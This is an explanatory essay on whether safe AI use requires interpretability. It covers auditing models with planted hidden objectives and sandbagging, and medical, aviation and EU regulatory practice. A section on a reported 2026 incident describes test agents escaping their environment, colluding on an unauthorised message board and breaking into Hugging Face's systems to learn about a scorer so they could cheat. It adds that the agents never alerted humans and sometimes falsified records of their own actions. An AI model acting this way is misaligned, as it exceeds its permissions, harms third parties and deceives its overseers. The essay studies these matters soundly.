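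People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But for the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels. Seeing the simple formula also didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to accept its price than to adjust it.

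The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat, and their later experiments support this. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants were told in a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula made no clear difference for them, but among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula did worse again.

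A second cause may have affected the results of the first two experiments. Participants had to guess the model's price before seeing it. People without the formula assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction by accident.

The participants were members of the public pricing flats with a very simple model, and doctors or engineers might use a formula better. The researchers had read the formula, so they knew that an extra bathroom would make the model's price wrong, and they designed the three-bathroom flat to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers find the model's weak points, even though it hindered participants who were judging a single flat.

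### Using the activity without explaining it

A neural network has no formula short enough to show anyone, so researchers have to extract something from its internal activity. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, re-expresses that activity as features people can try to name. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect when a user is asking a language model for something harmful.

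They compared the features with a linear probe. Like logistic regression, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, but its numbers come from inside the model. Using one requires access to the model's activity, but not an understanding of what the numbers mean.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, including disguised harmful ones and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included disguises that had not appeared in training. The researchers expected the autoencoder's features to do better on these, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that can use every number.

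The result was the opposite. The linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new kinds of prompt, on the same measure as in the pneumonia study. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training set. A detector with about twenty features could fit it and handle fresh prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activity, which suggests that the copy had lost some of the relevant information.

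The features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set consisted entirely of instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before they ran the comparison. This also benefited the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

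As with the asthma rule, a readable part of a model revealed a flaw in the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found such flaws about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors gave no consistent improvement.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind result shows. He argued in a comment that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He also wouldn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify prompts and never examine what it has found. By that standard, access to the model's activity was very useful for this task even though understanding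 that activity was not.

Marks thinks interpretability will be more valuable when no available data can distinguish two mechanisms. A model might have learned to give the correct answer, or to give whatever answer the human believes is correct. If the human is right in every example, the two mechanisms produce identical outputs, like the counting and difference networks for exclusive-or. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, because developers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead put it into creating examples where the two mechanisms give different answers. That may be possible while people can still work out the correct answers themselves, but it becomes harder when they can't.

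### Models with planted faults

Detecting harmful requests is a task that developers can define in advance, but in an audit nobody knows what the fault is or whether there is one. To test auditing methods, researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a model and ask other people, or other models, to find it.

Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025. Marks and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange text with the model.

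This result does not show how much looking inside helped, because the teams that could look inside the model could also read its training data. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had worked well in the game, and that training data had turned out to be easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised. Someone who finds the objective this way has learned something about how the model was made but may still know nothing about how it works. To separate the two advantages, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

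Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving their auditor no training data. They trained three kinds of model to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret. It received either the results of methods that use only the trained model's text or information extracted from the trained model's internal activity.

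The internal information usually helped the auditor when the models were answering ordinary questions. The researchers also extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before they had learned any secret. This didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The method therefore passed a version of the null test that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

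When the auditor relied on direct questions about the secret, the best text-based methods did much better than the internal ones. They let the auditor guess correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for two of the three kinds of model, but no method worked well for the third, whose secret was a word. The researchers think the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activity those methods read.

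The internal methods looked more effective in an earlier draft of the same paper. There, two of the three kinds of model had learned from a small set of examples, all related to the secret. As a result, their activity leaned towards the secret in general, which a footnote says made internal methods "unrealistically effective" for the secret word. For the final version, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples.

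The main reason to be careful with planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. A developer who adds a fault in one short burst of training may leave a conspicuous trace, whereas a fault that develops over many stages of training may be spread more thinly through the network. Cywiński and colleagues raise this possibility, and concede that a person might have discovered their models' secrets just by talking to the models for a while.

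Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 faulty behaviours in models, including flattery, inventing citations and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used a milder or a stronger form of training to stop the model from admitting it. This gave 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which could chat with each model and use one further tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

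With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool, which needed no internal access, raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied inputs for the auditor to learn from. The next two best tools used slightly different versions of this method and reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. For models that had learned the fault from documents and had the milder training against admitting it, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models that had learned it from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. One tool, which was meant to push the model's activity towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

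Some tools produced accurate evidence that the auditor failed to use. The auditor might call the tool too rarely, fail to separate the useful results from the noise, or see the right clue and not turn it into a guess. The people pricing flats also had the relevant information in front of them and had a similar difficulty using it. The AuditBench figures show what the internal tools added for one particular auditor, and a more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

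A later check raises doubts about some of the benchmark's models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before using them, and only 7 passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If a model hardly shows its fault, missing it is only a minor error by the auditor. The comparison model was Qwen3-14B, so the check probably covers the benchmark's smaller models, not the larger Llama models behind the success rates above. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all the Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

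These audits also did not test for false alarms, because every model in them had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some of the models were harmless. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could retrain the models. Internal probes correctly flagged one model that was hiding its abilities, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

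### Faults that nobody planted

Language models also have many odd habits that nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these habits and tested whether tools for looking inside a model help explain them.

In one example, researchers gave Google's model Gemma-3-27B a program to explain. The program contained a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min", so inputs of 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and this kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

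The researchers automated this kind of investigation:

1. Software gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour.
3. It changes the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A third model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation.

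A complete investigation costs one or two dollars. One investigation found that a model converting code to MATLAB, a programming language for engineers, had replaced a user's data with a sine wave because it had a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. The tendency also appeared with other MATLAB prompts, but never with the languages R or JavaScript.

To test the internal tools, Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. They already knew the answers from the experiments. A change counted as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved it by 15 or less. Opus sometimes had only the conversation to go on, and sometimes could also consult one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, that read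 the model's activity and describe it in words.

None of the tools improved Opus's predictions, although all three had helped auditors in earlier games with planted faults. The result held for two models under study, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The researchers had another model spend a night looking for better ways to use each tool, but it found none.

The tools' output sometimes improved Opus's answer, for example by revealing an association that the model had memorised. But about as often, it misled Opus or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the researchers had changed and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. When the researchers checked one tool, its output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. For instance, the output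 might mention "min" and "max" and also a wrong range, leaving Opus to guess whether the names caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read the model's activity, which excluded ablation. They ruled out interfering with the model because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. In practice, an engineer with the weights can interfere with the model, but one who wants to know what a changed prompt would do can also just change the prompt.

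The behaviours in this study were also visible in the model's text. Someone had already noticed each one, and the only question was what caused it. Internal tools might do better at finding natural faults that don't show up in a model's text, but this is very difficult to test. Researchers can score an audit only if they know the right answer, so they have to use natural faults that somebody has already found. People find most of those by watching what the model does, which means a collection of them will contain few that could be found only by looking inside.

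## How medicine, aviation and AI law handle unexplained systems

Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure form of it in 1897, and Bayer began selling it in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

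Regulators still approve some drugs when nobody knows how they work. Since 1962, US law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works, but not to explain how. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer must say so in the mechanism of action subsection of the official labelling for doctors.

### What trials and surveillance supply

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the drug is probably the reason. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, and half of them took aspirin daily for a month. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of the aspirin group had died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of the others. This evidence does not depend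 on Vane's discovery of how aspirin works.

Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes no such case is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding no cases in a trial of that size therefore suggests only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people take the drug, it could harm thousands of them, which is why regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve it.

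Surveillance of this kind found a serious danger in aspirin. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness of the liver and brain that mostly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Around 1980, US researchers found that children with the syndrome were far more likely to have taken aspirin than similar children who didn't have it. The US Surgeon General warned parents in 1982, and cases fell from 555 in the peak year to no more than 36 a year after 1987. Nobody has fully worked out how aspirin contributes to the illness. Doctors learned one of the conditions in which the drug is dangerous without knowing the mechanism, but only after it had been on sale for eighty years.

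Drugs need trials even when their mechanism is known. After researchers discovered that aspirin blocks two forms of an enzyme, Merck designed the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx) to spare the stomach by blocking only the form that mainly drives inflammation. It went on sale in 1999. In a later trial, patients who took it had heart attacks, strokes and other clots about twice as often as patients who took a placebo, and Merck withdrew it in 2004.

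### AI as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, and it has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. In 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients at ten clinics. IDx-DR detected about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

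Most AI medical devices need less evidence for approval than drugs do. Their makers show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Comparing these devices to drugs therefore makes the evidence for them look stronger than it usually is. Tests on old records are a poor substitute for a trial, as the pneumonia networks described earlier show. A trial in which the networks decided who went home could have revealed the asthma fault, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk.

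A manufacturer can also retrain a network after approval, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan stating which changes they intend to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application.

Regulators want users to know how a device works when that information exists. In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles that cover a model's logic "when available". US law also exempts some software that advises doctors from device regulation, but only if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Opaque software does not meet that condition, so regulators treat it as a device but do not ban it.

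### Tracing each line of flight software

Aviation regulators want far stronger assurance before a system enters service. An airliner system whose failure would be catastrophic should fail less than once in a billion flight hours on average. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no one can establish such a rate by testing. Regulators instead examine how engineers developed the software.

Engineers who write aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, under which they work from requirements. One requirement might be that the software allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground. The engineers divide this into more detailed requirements, such as which wheel sensors must report a load, and then write code for each. They keep records linking each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement. They also write tests from the requirements and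 record which code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. The unused branches that evolved programs tend to contain would fail this check.

When engineers train a network to find the runway in a camera image, they can write a requirement for the whole network, but nobody can say which requirement an individual weight serves. Recording which code runs is almost useless too, because the program that runs the network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. A single image makes every line of that loop run, whatever the weights are.

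In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from a system to its parts. It also says that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. EASA therefore shifts much of the burden of proof to the data and training, an approach it calls learning assurance.

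Under this approach, the applicant first defines the system's operating conditions. For the runway network, these might include certain airports, weather and times of day. The applicant then shows that the training data are correct and represent those conditions, and that the network performs well enough on images not used in training and remains stable under small disturbances. Once the system is in service, its operator watches for declining performance and changes in the data. EASA also asks for explanations at a level that suits the safety and operational context. For example, a pilot may need to know when to distrust the runway position, while an accident investigator may need more detail.

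None of this requires a full account of the mechanism. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 lists "limits to human comprehension" of a model's behaviour among its challenges. It also reports that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to AI that uses explicit rules and knowledge. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that software tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By that reasoning, engineers could use AlphaEvolve's multiplication method without assessing AlphaEvolve, provided the method itself had been verified in this way.

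The 2024 paper covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight, and EASA does not present it as definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third version, which adds reinforcement learning and explores systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA is also drafting formal specifications. It published the first proposal for these in November 2025 to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026.

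### Proving a bound

Tests on sample images leave other possible images unchecked. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range.

The counting network for exclusive-or is small enough to verify by hand. It outputs *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, where *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Suppose its inputs come from slightly noisy sensors, so that *a* is anywhere from 0.9 to 1 and *b* is anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The output should be close to 1, and the aim is to prove that it always stays above 0.5.

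1. The sum *a* + *b* is between 0.9 and 1.1, so *h*₁ is too.
2. Subtracting 1 gives a number between −0.1 and 0.1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.1.
3. The output can't be lower than the smallest *h*₁ minus twice the largest *h*₂, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

This covers infinitely many inputs at once. The bound is conservative, because *h*₁ is never at its smallest when *h*₂ is at its largest, and the output never falls below 0.9.

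This caution makes the proof fail when there is more noise. If *a* can be as low as 0.8 and *b* as high as 0.2, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the output, which is below 0.5. Splitting the problem according to whether the second unit is on fixes this. If *a* + *b* is at most 1, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is *a* + *b*, which is at least 0.8. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, the output is 2 − (*a* + *b*), which is also at least 0.8, so the claim holds in both cases.

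The proof uses the weights but no explanation of them. The lopsided network has no description simpler than its own arithmetic, yet it is easier to verify for the first pair of ranges. Its second unit stays off throughout those ranges, so its output is *a* + 2*b*, and the first attempt gives the exact minimum of 0.9.

Splitting requires more computation in larger networks. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software avoids most of the splits, but probably no method can always avoid them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to check once someone has found it, but a fast way of always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

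One of these problems is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, such as "*x* or *y* or *z*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can test that condition by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*), which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up the results for all the conditions, and further units can rule out fractional inputs. The network's output then reaches the number of conditions only if some choice satisfies them all. A method that could always quickly check whether the output stays below that number would therefore solve the original problem quickly too.

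Katz and colleagues verified useful properties of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, built to advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved, for instance, that some of the networks would never advise an unnecessary turn in certain situations. They also found an input for which one of the tested properties failed. Verification software has improved a great deal since then. A 2022 competition included an image network with 138 million weights, but the proofs covered only small changes to particular images. Proofs about small control networks can cover a wide range of situations.

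A proof also requires someone to write the condition as mathematics. This is easy for "do not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away", but nobody has done it for "recognise every runway" or "do not help with a crime". Many of the behaviours people worry about in language models therefore have no exact statement to prove.

### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers can use words such as "appropriate" and leave courts to settle what they mean. The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its articles come closest to requiring an explanation:

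- **Article 13** requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.
- **Article 14** requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
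- **Article 86** gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but not to critical infrastructure.

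None of these articles requires anyone to know how the system works internally. A bank can learn a system's limitations by testing it. It can also tell a rejected applicant that the system scored her below the cut-off mainly because of her short employment history, which it could find out by changing the employment history and running the system again. The Act's list of technical documents comes closer to requiring an explanation of the mechanism, because it includes the system's "general logic", but a description of the architecture and training method might satisfy that.

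EU judges have accepted a similar approach under data protection law. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that sending her a complex formula would not be enough to explain the decision, but that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be.

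An explanation can be clear and meaningful and still be wrong. Claude's account of carrying the 1 explained addition clearly, but it didn't match what the researchers found inside the model. Article 86 includes no test for detecting such a mismatch.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so it is unlikely to have much effect before those dates.

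### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Most ran on an internal research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published its own report in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days they had spent at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The three relied mainly on two text sources: a dump of about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their chains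 of thought.

The message board helped to show how the attack spread. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The chains of thought suggested that many of the agents had tasks that seemed impossible, and that they wanted to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator who had only the server logs might well have concluded that the agents were simply stealing answers.

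Agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but none alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks drove the behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work.

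### What stayed uncertain

Most transcripts were missing a little activity, and in about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified some records of their own actions. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

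The agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their chains of thought, which makes the chains better evidence of motive. But even a chain of thought that looks honest could leave out a reason. There was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not be sure that it had never misled them.

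METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the question of how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that such investigations should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

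OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from earlier training runs. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during training, and that both had sometimes earned reward. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common but became more serious. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. That is plausible, but its report does not describe training a similar model without the tool to see whether the behaviour still appeared.

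Knowledge of the model's internals seems to have played little or no part. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. OpenAI says it used its "latest research techniques" but does not say what they were. It may have examined a model's internals, but it reports no findings from weights or internal activity. Such work could in principle have tested whether the written reasoning was complete. Axios quotes Google DeepMind as saying that its interpretability tools are meant to reveal discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state.

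OpenAI's remedies don't require explaining the model either. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, training models against the behaviours it found and extending its automatic monitoring of chains of thought. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes that claim in hindsight, and the monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, which GPT-6 Astra does less reliably than its predecessor.

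OpenAI had also seen warning signs before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

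## The argument over whether safe use requires understanding

Regulators approve drugs even when nobody can explain how they work, and OpenAI's remedies after the Hugging Face attack did not involve explaining its model. People who disagree about whether powerful AI systems need such an explanation mostly accept the same facts about those systems. They differ over what evidence of safety should satisfy a builder, and over how far a good track record can replace an explanation of how the system works.

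### Understanding as a condition of use

The best-known argument that a track record is not enough comes from Amodei's essay on interpretability. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training can give a model tendencies that nobody intended, perhaps including a tendency to deceive people or seek power.
2. Deception is exactly what people are trying to detect, so a model's outward behaviour is not reliable evidence that it is absent.
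3. To deal with these risks, people therefore have to see inside models much more clearly than they can now.
4. Coming systems will be central to the economy, technology and national security, and will act with a great deal of autonomy.

He concludes that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". To support the second premise, he compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may reveal something, but nobody would rely on it.

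The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because nobody is totally ignorant of how these systems work. When he wrote, Anthropic's researchers could already trace a model's reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin. He clearly wants far more than that, but he doesn't say how much understanding would be enough to deploy a system, and he says the matter is not all-or-nothing. The step from the second premise to the third is also doubtful. If outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, internal evidence might be unreliable too, and in the audits of models with planted faults, text-based methods often did better than methods that examined the models' internals. Internal methods might do better against a model that was more skilled at deception.

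According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in the journal *Science* in 2026 that people should keep enough insight into AI for meaningful oversight. They don't ask anyone to understand every parameter, and they think even partial understanding is useful if it catches risks early.

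Horvitz and West fear that the chance to do this is shrinking. AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, so performance can improve while people learn less and less about what changed. Agents that talk mostly to each other may gradually stop using language people can follow. Assistants that stay active for long periods may build up detailed models of their users' fears and needs, while the users understand the assistants no better. People may also lose interest in asking. Pettersen (2026) quotes their warning in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* that people could end up relying on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

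People can guide a process without understanding it, although the warning links the two. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years by keeping seed from the best plants, without knowing what a gene was. They could do this because they saw a bad harvest within a year and lost only that year's crop. If an AI system's failures are as visible and limited, its users may manage without understanding it. Horvitz and West's argument is stronger for systems whose failures stay hidden or do lasting damage.

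Pettersen, writing on a personal blog, asks for much less understanding than Amodei does. He considers a system intelligible in practice if people can find out things like what information it uses, what its designers wanted it to optimise and what it cannot know. Builders can work out most of this from their records of how they produced the system. By this standard, a company could make a language model intelligible without knowing its mechanism.

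### Readable models for high stakes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often accept opacity when they don't have to. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, builders should use a model that people can read instead of adding an explanation to an opaque one.

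Her first reason is that such explanations are often wrong. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the opaque one. The match can't be perfect, because then the simpler model could replace the opaque one. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which.

An explanation may match a model's outputs nearly every time and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS took race into account. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in such data, so a simple model that uses race can closely imitate a tool that doesn't. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS worked,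 not that COMPAS is fair.

Her second reason is that a readable model often costs nothing in accuracy. She gives an example that software derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years in three cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

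It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Someone has to enter those factors by hand, and if each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

The three rules also came from an automatic search, but one with a different score. The software looked for the list that minimised

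(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Experimenters who evolve programs sometimes deduct points for length in the same way.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin says that people could probably read it if its owner published it, so it is opaque because it is secret. The comparison shows that a secret formula can be no better than three public rules, but it does not show that neural networks cannot improve on such rules.

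### Whether accuracy has to suffer

There is a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well when outcomes are partly a matter of luck. Many different models then predict the outcomes about equally well, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Statisticians call this collection of good models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

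*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, tried many ways of making a model more complex and gained nothing. The readable models did better than the black boxes, possibly because their faults were easier to find and fix. Rudin had a similar experience when she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, but being able to read the models let the team correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

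Readable models do score lower in some other comparisons. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and the readable model 0.900, on the same measure as in the pneumonia study. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug research tasks, where the opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin, and another on policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. A hospital might well give up a point or two of accuracy to see something like the asthma rule.

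The 2026 comparison also challenges Rudin's claim that explanations are too unreliable to use. It builds a predictor from the explanation alone and measures how much worse it does than the original model. It finds that the loss was small on the datasets it studied, but that the loss comes from dependence between the facts the model uses. Age, criminal record and race depend on one another, so the result offers little reassurance in the case that worried Rudin.

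Readable models can also be harder to understand than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that people who follow such a model by hand may find reasons that don't matter. Suppose a woman of 40 has five prior offences. Someone going down Rudin's list would say that she is not a man aged 18 to 20, is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences. Only the last reason is needed, because the list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three offences, whatever their age or sex. This is easy to see with three rules but not with fifty, and the paper recommends having software work out which reasons are necessary, which it can do very quickly for lists and decision trees.

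Rudin's position depends on the data having meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems can't be modelled adequately in a readable form. Language is the obvious example. OpenAI's sparse models come closest to a readable language model, but they need far more computation than ordinary ones.

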